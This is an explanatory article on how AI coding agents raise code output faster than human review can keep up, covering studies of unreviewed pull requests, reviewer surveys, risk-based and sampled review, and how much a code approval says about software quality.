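The researchers also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises 341.4 percent. Woodruff worries that managers who see the second number will be tempted to set targets for approval time, which a team can meet by reading less.

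### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a much larger gap between code and finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The earlier date mattered because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

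AI coding tools increase output less at each step toward a finished product. With the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before, but they opened only 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked in 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

The researchers explain this with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. If code and human effort have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity) and both start at 1, one step of the model looks like this:

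```
output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

code doubles:             output ≈ 1.21
code increases tenfold:   output ≈ 1.26
code increases no end:    output ≈ 1.26
```

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. After the first doubling, more code adds almost nothing unless people also do more of the later work, such as review.

The number of releases may understate how much code reached users, because a project that publishes monthly can put three times as many changes into each version. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing, but people's total use of them in the first three months after launch hadn't risen. Use depends on whether people want an app as well as whether it works, and the researchers could judge software quality only indirectly.

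The 17-fold increase in lines is compatible with Chen and Stratton's 44 percent. Demirer and colleagues measured individuals who had started using the tools, mostly in public projects, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely used an agent.

### Pull requests without a recorded review

On public GitHub projects, many of the extra pull requests get no visible review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They then compared agents with people in the projects where their data included pull requests from both.

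| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by AI and people | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Reviewed by people only | 4% | 6% | 17% |

In the shared repositories, agents' pull requests got a review slightly more often than people's did, so the 61 percent does not necessarily mean that reviewers neglect agents' work. The difference comes from the other repositories. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests, of which 17,840, or 74 percent, had no recorded review. Agents apparently submit much of their work to projects where visible review is rare.

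People took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the pull requests in the shared repositories, whether an agent or a person wrote them. But on agent-written pull requests, 26 percent of people's comments were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2 percent on pull requests written by people. Such an instruction counts as human participation even if the person who wrote it never read the diff.

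The count can also err in the other direction. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell whether someone had read and approved it silently or hadn't read it. They also didn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) examined whether agents make reviewers careless. The study followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agent activity began, along with 228 developers in repositories without it. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this happened in both groups. The clearest effect of agents was that pull request descriptions became 77 percent longer.

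These findings seem to conflict with the slower, more heavily commented reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms. Both studies subtract the general trend, which explains part of the conflict. Reviews could be getting less detailed everywhere while reviewers at firms with agents still comment more than they would have without them, as in the example where comments fell from 4.0 to 3.5 instead of to 2.5. Duma's figures describe one period and don't measure what agents changed.

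Awan found no sign that agents altered review, while Chen and Stratton found a large effect. The most likely reason is that they studied different settings. A company can require an approval and move paid staff from coding to reviewing, so extra pull requests pile up in a queue. The volunteers who maintain an open-source project can close a pull request, ignore it or merge it without comment.

### What reviewers report

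Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy reviewing loads at a large multinational software company, then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22 percent said easier. Sixty percent said overly large changes had become more common, and 13 percent said less common. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

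Some of the pressure comes from authors. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues are the most likely to try an AI reviewer. The survey went to people who had recently posted a review comment, so it probably underrepresents those who approve changes silently.

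*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in a typical human-submitted change rose 105.9 percent in a year, while changes per developer rose 51 percent. Together, these increases suggest about three times as much code per developer (2.059 × 1.51). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

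A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, is consistent with this, though its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer and so had an interest in the result. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45 percent of the 377 respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Forty-seven percent said their organizations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14 percent had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

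Newman and colleagues cite *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which describes a company where managers ordered staff to double their output with AI. The review workload grew just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review.

### A daily reviewing budget

Suppose a team receives 20 changes a day, each 300 lines long:

```
lines to read:  20 × 300    = 6,000
reading time:   6,000 / 400 = 15 reviewer-hours a day
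```

At 200 lines an hour, the slower speed, which the evidence on detection supports, the team needs 30 hours. Having a second person review every change doubles either figure, and neither includes time to review changes again after they are fixed.

The median respondent in Newman's survey spent six to ten hours a week on review. Five people who each review for seven and a half hours a week provide 37.5 hours, half of the 75 the team needs. More people might not volunteer for the rest. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7 percent of their time reviewing. That is 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, so the team would need 27 people.

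Reviewers also aren't interchangeable. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. If only two of the five reviewers know the payroll program, too many payroll changes will overwhelm them while the other three have time to spare.

The team can divide its seven and a half hours in several ways. To compare them, suppose that the day's 20 changes contain ten defects and that reviewers reading 400 lines an hour find half of the defects in the code they read. Suppose also that the team can pick out eight risky changes, which contain seven of the ten defects.

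| Approach | Changes merged | Defects found | Defects merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 20 at 400 lines an hour (needs 15 hours) | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Read all 20 at 800 lines an hour | 20 | about 4.6 | about 5.4 |
| Accept only ten changes | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Read the eight riskiest and two of the rest | 20 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Read ten at random | 20 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

### Reading everything faster

The strategy in the second row works surprisingly well because, by Paulk's estimate, doubling the review speed lowers the detection rate by only 2.5 to 5 percentage points, whereas skipping a change misses all of its defects.

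Nobody has tested that estimate on people reading agents' code at 800 lines an hour. Still, the detection rate for quick reading would have to fall from 50 percent to below 37.5 percent before selecting changes by risk found more defects, and to below 25 percent before selecting them at random did. A team therefore shouldn't assume that a quick reading is worse than no reading.

The approach stops working as volume grows. If the team's code tripled, as code per developer did at Meta, reviewers would have to read 2,400 lines an hour to finish in seven and a half hours, far above the 1,000 at which Smart Bear doubted that people were looking at the code. Reviewers who read everything faster would also rush through a payroll calculation just as they would a renamed variable.

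Officially, every line still gets read, but the first things a hurried reviewer skips are probably opening related files, running examples and asking what a number is based on. The review log will show shorter reviews, and planting known defects in changes would show whether reviewers had begun to miss more.

### Capping submissions

If the team accepts only ten changes a day, people read everything that goes into the shared code. The team merges half as many defects as it would with the full 15 hours of reading, but only because it merges half as many changes, with the same number of defects per change.

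A cap therefore makes sense if many of the changes aren't worth having. Twenty-six percent of Newman's respondents said that at least half the time, they encountered pull requests that addressed something unimportant or unnecessary. A team limited to ten changes may drop these first.

The cap should apply to lines rather than pull requests. Otherwise, authors can combine their work into ten changes of 600 lines, and reviewers again have 6,000 lines a day to read. Authors also have to slow their agents down. If agents keep producing 20 changes a day and the team reads ten, 200 will be waiting after 20 working days, many of them based on an outdated version of the code.

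A team can also set conditions that a change must meet before it enters the review queue. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners what makes an AI-authored pull request worth reviewing. Respondents wanted a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged. Similarly, when Newman's respondents chose the two most helpful practices from a list of organizational and workflow practices, they most often chose having authors review their own changes first.

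These conditions shift work to authors, which seems fair when an author has spent a minute on a prompt and a reviewer would spend 45 minutes on the result. They may also discourage newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 open-source repositories, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than the rate expected had there been no AI-generated contributions.

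With a cap, unread code either waits in the queue or never gets written. The cap is failing if the oldest waiting change keeps getting older, pull requests get longer, or people start using emergency exceptions for ordinary work. It is also failing if an urgent security fix waits behind ten cosmetic changes, so the team needs to order the queue by importance.

### Reading by risk

Many reviewers already choose what to read closely. In Newman's survey, 57 percent said they had become more selective about what they looked at within a pull request, and 36 percent said they had begun to use risk to decide how closely to read one.

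Meta uses a system called RADAR to choose which changes to merge without human review. It first excludes ineligible changes, such as those to code covered by financial-reporting law. A model then scores each remaining change by how likely it is to cause a failure in the running service. For most AI-written changes, only the safest 20 percent qualify, but the limit is 50 percent for types of task with a good record. An AI reviewer must also classify every edit as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and the change must pass automated checks. RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes, and people review the rest.

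Adams and colleagues report that programmers reverted changes reviewed by RADAR one-third as often as other changes, and that production incidents were one-fiftieth as common. These ratios don't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because it handles only changes chosen for their low risk. The paper gives an example of how strongly such a score can sort changes, in which flagging 10 percent of them catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents:

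```
flagged changes:    60% of incidents / 10% of changes = 6.0
remaining changes:  40% of incidents / 90% of changes ≈ 0.44
```

The flagged changes would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, regardless of who reviewed them. To measure RADAR's own effect, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

In the same example, people who read only the flagged tenth never see the changes behind 40 percent of incidents. The score also leaves out defects that don't cause incidents. A sales chart that always omits the latest week won't crash anything, so training a model on incidents doesn't teach it to flag that defect.

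A team without such a model can estimate the expected cost of leaving a change unread, which is the chance of a defect multiplied by the damage it would do:

```
payroll change:  2% chance × $20,000 = $400
internal chart:  20% chance × $500   = $100
```

The payroll change deserves review first, although it is only a tenth as likely to contain a defect. If both changes take equally long to read and reviewers are equally good at finding defects in each, an hour spent on the payroll change prevents four times as much expected damage.

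Using a risk score to divide reviewing time can fail without anyone noticing. Reviewers find defects where they look, so they will record defects in the high-risk group and almost none elsewhere, even if the score is poor. If the team then uses those records to improve the score, reviewers will spend even more time on the same kinds of changes. Later bug fixes can partly correct this bias, but they take months to accumulate.

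### Sampling what nobody reads

Reading ten changes at random catches the fewest defects of any option in the table and gives little protection against a rare disaster. If one change in a thousand would delete customers' records, that change has a 50 percent chance of being read and, if read, a 50 percent chance of being caught, so it gets through 75 percent of the time.

A random sample serves a different purpose: estimating how many defects are in the code nobody read. The fourth row of the table therefore includes two changes from outside the risky group. They should be chosen at random after submission, and reviewers should read them as carefully as the others. The eight risky changes take six hours and these two take one and a half, which uses the whole budget.

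Over 20 working days, the team receives 240 lower-risk changes and reads 40 of them. Suppose reviewers find a defect in three of the 40. If they catch half of the defective changes they read, the estimate is

```
share defective in sample:  (3 / 40) / 0.5 = 15%
defective among unread:     0.15 × 200     = 30 changes
```

The three defects that reviewers recorded thus suggest that about 30 defective changes went into the shared code unread. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three defects found in 40 changes. Even if the detection rate is exactly one-half, the 95 percent range for the share of defective changes runs from about 3 to 41 percent, or from 6 to 82 of the 200 changes.

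When reviewers find no defects in a sample of *n* changes, the true rate of finds could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For a month's sample of 40 changes, that is 7.5 percent. Since reviewers miss half of the defects, up to 15 percent of the lower-risk changes could be defective. To lower the 15 percent limit to 2 percent, the team would need about 300 sampled changes with no finds, which would take seven and a half months at two a day.

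Random sampling was not among the strategies Newman and colleagues listed in their survey. Meta instead checks that each type of automated task has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and has a low rate of reverts and rejections, and it can pause a task that causes trouble. That check depends on somebody noticing the harm. A sample can reveal a problem earlier, provided the team decides beforehand how many defects would make reading compulsory again for that type of change. If the limit were two defects a month, the three in the example would exceed it.

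## Deciding what an approval says about the outcome

Sampling shows a team how many defects go into the shared code unread. Changes that people have read and approved can be defective too, so the team also needs to know how far it can rely on an approval. The case for relying on it completely has four premises:

1. A change's defects are visible in its diff.
2. A careful reader finds most of them, and the author repairs them correctly.
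3. If every change is sound, the software made of those changes is sound.
4. The request behind each change stated what people wanted.

If all four held, a team could tell from its approvals roughly how the software would turn out, but each holds for only some changes. An approval makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. How much confidence it justifies depends heavily on how often the author gets changes right before review.

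### Testing the premises

The missing "+ 1" in the sales chart is visible in the changed lines. Other defects depend on code elsewhere, and some depend on facts outside the code. Suppose an agent writes a query that lists a customer's past orders. It runs instantly on a test database of 200 orders, but the shop's real database has 50 million and no quick way to look them up by customer, so the page times out. A reviewer who knows only the code has no reason to object to the diff, though someone who runs that database might.

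Reviewers also don't reliably find most visible defects. In experiments, they found about half of the ordinary faults and as few as 3 percent of the security faults. The author then has to act on what they find. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, quote a developer who complained that after a reviewer asks for changes, "there is no guarantee that the person fixed the changes".

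Two changes that are each correct can cause a defect when merged, even if they are reviewed at the same time. Suppose two agents start from the same version of a web shop. One changes the price lookup function to return cents instead of dollars and updates all the existing code that calls it. The other adds a gift-card page that calls the same function and expects dollars. Each diff is correct for the version it started from, and the two touch different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict. A $25 gift card now costs $2,500, even though both reviewers read their diffs correctly.

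Requests often leave out part of what people want. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that contributors to open-source projects often settle the details of a change in long discussions, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example from that benchmark, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. One request was to make a diagram-drawing tool show the type information in Python code. Many valid solutions failed because the tests also expected a function with a particular name, which wasn't needed to solve the problem.

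Unlike an unstated function name, which matters little outside a benchmark, an unstated purpose can matter a lot. The shop owner asked for a smoother sales line, and the seven-day average provides one. But if the owner mainly used the chart to see how busy Saturdays were, the average has removed that information. A reviewer can't discover this problem by comparing the diff with the request.

### What one approval is worth

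A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much an approval can tell a team:

```
assumed:  70 of 100 changes are sound
          reviewers approve 90% of sound changes and 40% of faulty ones

sound and approved:          70 × 0.90 = 63
faulty and approved:         30 × 0.40 = 12
share of approved changes
that are sound:              63 / (63 + 12) = 84%
```

Reviewers have stopped 18 of the 30 faulty changes, yet about one approved change in six is still faulty. If the reviewers stay the same and only the author's reliability varies, the result changes a great deal:

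| Changes that are sound before review | Approved changes that are sound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 98% | 99% |

On these assumptions, a sound change is 2.25 times as likely to be approved as a faulty one (0.90 / 0.40), so approval multiplies the odds that a change is sound by 2.25, whoever wrote it. If the author is right 70 percent of the time, approval raises the odds from 70 to 30 to 157.5 to 30, which is an 84 percent chance that the change is sound. An unreviewed change from an author who is right 84 percent of the time is equally likely to be sound.

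Better reviewing also raises the share of approved changes that are sound. If reviewers approved only 20 percent of faulty changes, that share would be 91 percent. If they approved every sound change and 95 percent of faulty ones, it would be 71 percent, and approval would be almost no evidence that a change is sound.

A team can't read any of this from its approval records. Suppose reviewers approve 75 of 100 changes, as in the calculation above. The same total could come from an author who is right only half of the time and reviewers who approve 60 percent of faulty changes:

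```
70 sound, 30 faulty, 40% of faulty approved:  63 + 12 = 75 approved, 84% sound
50 sound, 50 faulty, 60% of faulty approved:  45 + 30 = 75 approved, 60% sound
```

To tell these cases apart and judge how much to trust an approval, the team needs either a measured detection rate, for example from planted defects, or evidence of how the author's changes turned out.

The assumed 90 percent approval rate for sound changes may be too high. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes a trial in which four maintainers of three open-source projects judged patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The trial included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these.

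Some of those patches may have had real faults, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks. They also considered about 85 percent of the human patches to be at least 80 percent ready, so many of the rejections were probably over details. Even so, about one in three patches that had passed review once failed the second time. If reviewers approve 68 percent of sound changes instead of 90 percent, the share of approved changes that are sound in the first calculation falls from 84 to 80 percent.

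The trial mainly covered 296 patches written by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests.

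The newest of these models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current agents may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. Nobody merged the patches, so the trial can't show which of the rejected ones would have caused trouble.

### Counting the defects that remain

Sorting changes into sound and faulty ignores how many defects each one has. Suppose the number of defects in a change follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. Suppose also that reviewers have a 60 percent chance of finding each defect and that every repair works. The number of remaining defects then also follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none remains is *e* to the power of minus the average number left:

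```
assumed:  review finds 60% of defects, and every repair works

10 defects on average:   10 × 0.4 = 4.0 left    e^−4.0 ≈  2% chance that none remains
 1 defect on average:     1 × 0.4 = 0.4 left    e^−0.4 ≈ 67% chance that none remains
```

The reviewers are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the author. For changes with ten defects to reach 67 percent, reviewers would have to find 96 percent of the defects, well above the average for any group of unaided readers in the experiments. Changes would also reach 67 percent if the author made a tenth as many mistakes.

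The model also gives a reason for caution about changes that needed many repairs. Suppose half of a team's changes average ten defects and the other half average one, and nobody knows which are which. If a reviewer finds five defects in a change, it almost certainly comes from the worse half. After the author fixes all five, the chance that no defects remain is about 2 percent. If an equally careful reviewer finds no defects, the change almost certainly comes from the better half, and the chance that it has none is about 67 percent.

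If reviewers find five defects in one change and none in another, the first may deserve a second reviewer even after the five are fixed, because they suggest the author may have made other mistakes in it. People may still feel more confident about that change because its review clearly achieved something. The comparison holds only if both reviewers actually read the code, since someone who skims a change will also find nothing.

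### A series of approved changes

Small doubts about single changes add up over a series. If each approved change is sound with the probability in the table, and the changes are independent, the chance that all 20 changes in a series are sound is:

```
author right 70% of the time:   0.84^20   ≈  3%
author right 90% of the time:   0.953^20  ≈ 38%
author right 98% of the time:   0.991^20  ≈ 83%
```

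About three in every 20 approved changes from the least reliable of these authors are faulty. That may be tolerable in an internal tool whose users report problems, but not in a payroll system.

Mistakes by one author are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misunderstands how a shop records refunds may repeat the mistake in six changes, and a reviewer who shares the misunderstanding will approve all six. Faults are then concentrated in fewer series, so the chance of a flawless series is higher than in a calculation that assumes independence, but each flawed series has more faults.

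None of this includes faults that arise only from a combination, like the gift-card price. Suppose any two changes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting in a way that neither diff shows:

```
 20 changes:   20 × 19 / 2 =   190 pairs    about 0.2 conflicts expected
100 changes:  100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs    about 5 conflicts expected
```

Five times as many changes produce about 26 times as many conflicts. The one-in-a-thousand chance is invented, and most pairs of changes in a large program are unrelated. But if agents increase the number of changes, conflicts could grow faster than the number of approvals.

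A series of changes can also fail even when no two of them conflict. Suppose 40 changes each add a twentieth of a second to the time a page takes to load. Each reviewer can reasonably accept that delay, but together the changes make the page load two seconds slower. Only someone who measures the page's total load time would see the problem.

Some projects give extra scrutiny to changes that affect how parts fit together. In 2013, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, required a "super review" by one of about 30 senior developers for changes to core infrastructure or to the way modules interact. After controlling for size and other factors, Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers missed bugs less often in these changes, both across Mozilla and in its largest module, but they found no measurable difference in the Firefox module. A super review still examines one change at a time.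 To catch the gift-card fault, a team would have to test the combined code before the second merge and include a test that checks the price of a gift card.

### Whether reviewed code has fewer defects later

Several research teams have used project records to test whether code review is associated with fewer later defects. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied four releases of three open-source toolkits, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a folder of code), they calculated the share of changes that were reviewed and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after the release.

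Components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, after allowing for factors such as size and earlier defects. But the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Without those adjustments, the paper's counts vary even more:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
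| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

The fully reviewed components of ITK did worse than the rest. Reviewers covered 344 of ITK's 352 changes, so many of the other components may have hardly changed and had little chance to acquire a new defect.

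How people reviewed also seemed to matter. In all three releases with enough data, fully reviewed components had more later defects when more changes went in without discussion. The best-known result, that poor participation could mean up to five additional defects, refers to components of Qt 5.0.0 in which at least 84 percent of changes had no approval except the author's own. McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so "one defect" in their estimates can mean a small fraction of one.

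Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, compared commits with and without a recorded review in three other open-source projects. They used the SZZ algorithm to identify the commits that had led to bugs. In the office suite LibreOffice, 5.6 percent of unreviewed commits and 2.8 percent of reviewed ones had led to a bug. They also report a lower rate for reviewed commits in Android and in Scilab, a numerical computing program, though their percentages for Android don't match their own table.

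Commit size probably doesn't explain this difference in LibreOffice and Scilab. Larger commits are more likely to be blamed for a bug, and the reviewed commits in those projects were somewhat larger. Bavota and Russo also suggest that developers write more readable code when they know a colleague will read it. If they take more care over correctness too, some of the benefit of review comes before the reviewer opens the diff. Nobody has shown that an agent works more carefully because a person will read its change.

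### Why these comparisons can mislead

None of these researchers chose changes for review at random. Only about one in ten LibreOffice commits was reviewed, and those commits may have differed from the rest in authorship or risk. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that another factor influences both the amount of review and the number of later defects. Qt's serial-port code is a likely example. It had many defects after release and hardly any reviewed changes, but developers had written much of it in an experimental area before the project adopted its review tool.

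Confounding can also make a helpful practice look harmful. Suppose a project has 100 routine and 100 difficult changes, and that discussing a change halves its chance of causing a bug. Reviewers sensibly discuss 80 of the difficult changes and only 20 of the routine ones:

```
assumed:  without discussion, 2% of routine and 20% of difficult changes cause a bug

discussed:      20 routine × 1%  +  80 difficult × 10%  =  8.2 bugs per 100 changes
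not discussed:  80 routine × 2%  +  20 difficult × 20%  =  5.6 bugs per 100 changes
```

The discussed changes cause more bugs, even though discussion helped every one of them. This may be why Kononenko and colleagues found that changes with more reviewer comments were more likely to contain a missed bug. The same pattern would appear if comments were a sign that a change had many defects, as in the example with five repairs.

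*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated McIntosh's analysis on Qt and extended it to Google's Chrome browser. It compared statistical models with and without review measures. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62 percent of the variation in later defects with the review measures and 61 percent without them. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66 and 64 percent. The review measures that seemed important also changed from one release to the next.

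They then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which measures depend directly on which others. It showed no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Changes without discussion, for example, tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. This would explain much of the earlier finding about discussion even if discussion itself had no effect.

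In their replication, Krutauz and colleagues showed that once a team knows a component's size, authors and history, its review records add little to predictions of its later defects. This doesn't show that review is useless. Chrome required a review of every change, so the researchers could compare more review with less, but not with none. Adjusting for earlier defects could also remove part of a real effect. If hurried reviewers let those defects through and are still hurrying, the component's history partly reflects the quality of its reviews.

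Estimates of how many approved changes contain a bug vary even more. Kononenko and colleagues found that 54 percent of Mozilla's 28,127 reviews in 2013 approved a change later traced to a bug. For reviewed commits in LibreOffice, the figure was 2.8 percent. This roughly 20-fold gap is too large to come from reviewer quality alone, and is probably due mainly to differences in what each study counted as a bug fix.

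Mozilla used its bug tracker for new features as well as faults, and about 80 percent of all its commits referred to an entry there. The researchers could not separate the two, so they treated all of these commits as fixes. If a developer extended a working function, SZZ could identify the commit that had created it as the source of a bug. Bavota and Russo counted a commit as a fix only if it mentioned the number of an entry that the project had classified as a bug and closed as fixed. The Mozilla figure is therefore almost certainly too high, and the LibreOffice figure is probably too low.

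In Mozilla's records, reviewers missed more bugs when they had longer queues, less experience or larger changes to read, which agrees with other evidence about working conditions. But models that included these and other factors explained only 12 to 17 percent of the variation.

### How long agents' code lasts

Researchers have started to follow agents' code after it is merged, and their results depend even more on how they measure. A common measure is survival, the time until somebody changes or deletes a line. Earlier studies disagreed on whether agents' code survives longer than people's, about as long, or less long. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) therefore repeats the comparison under 88 combinations of reasonable choices of method. It follows 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, and about half of the pull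 requests came from agents.

For agents that worked under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of analysis affected the size of the difference but generally not its direction. In the main version of the researchers' earlier analysis, these agents' lines were about 24 percent less likely than human lines in the same project to be altered at any given moment. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the choice of analysis. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was altered sooner. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only three did, which was no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. None of the analyses found a difference within projects.

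Seemingly minor decisions had large effects. About a third of the human lines were in files copied from elsewhere or generated by tools, compared with under 4 percent of the agents' lines. Including those files raised the share of altered human lines from 30 to 50 percent. When the researchers looked for security-related words in commit messages, a loose search for "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. That mistake alone made agents' code appear to need much more preventive maintenance.

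Even a perfect measure of survival wouldn't show whether approved changes were sound. People change good code to add features, and they leave faulty code alone when they haven't noticed the fault. If nobody noticed the sales chart's missing week for two years, the defective line would count as a success.

Studies that look only at repairs address the question more directly. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab report that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether a verified fix to the same file followed within 30 days, and found that the odds of one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. Xia and Miller found that lines written by agents were changed about as often as lines written by people but corrected more often. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied that design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they identified corrective commits.

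These lines came from pull requests opened by August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents. A count of repairs also doesn't measure how many defects reviewers caught.

### What a reviewer can see before users do

Outcomes have weaknesses of their own, and a reviewer sometimes learns things that months of use wouldn't reveal. The vacation program that accepted negative numbers of days is a good example. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a negative number and employees make 20 requests a day:

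```
fault appears within a month (600 requests):    1 − 0.9999^600   ≈  6%
fault appears within a year (7,300 requests):   1 − 0.9999^7300  ≈ 52%
```

In the experiment, 21 percent of reviewers found this fault in one reading. At the assumed rate, it would take almost four months of use to have the same chance of exposing the fault. Employees might also never report a fault that pays them. About two-thirds of reviewers found the SQL injection. Review has an even greater advantage there, because ordinary use may never trigger the vulnerability and the first sign of it could be a stolen database.

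A month without complaints is therefore weak evidence about rare faults, just as an approval is weak evidence about faults outside the diff. Faults that affect every use are easier to detect by checking the results. The owner can find the missing week in the sales chart in a minute by comparing the chart with that week's takings, without reading any code.

Early outcomes are also almost useless for judging maintainability, because software can work well for a year and still be hard to change. Bavota and Russo found that reviewed commits did substantially more for readability than unreviewed ones in all three projects, according to an automated measure. METR's maintainers cited code quality as one of their reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. In an earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), the evaluators also checked for missing tests and documentation, which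 a user of the software would never notice.

Replacing approvals with a count of failures or reverts would therefore be a mistake, because an agent judged only by problems in the code's first month could write code that nobody can safely change later. If a reviewer rejects working code because it is hard to follow, a first month without problems doesn't prove the reviewer wrong.

A team can keep both kinds of evidence by deciding, when it approves a change, what it will check afterwards. The reviewer writes down what they couldn't establish from the diff, who will check it, and when. For the order-history page, whoever runs the database might time the query on real data the day after the merge. For the sales chart, the owner could compare the last point with the week's takings after seven days, and repeat the check whenever another change touches the sales data.
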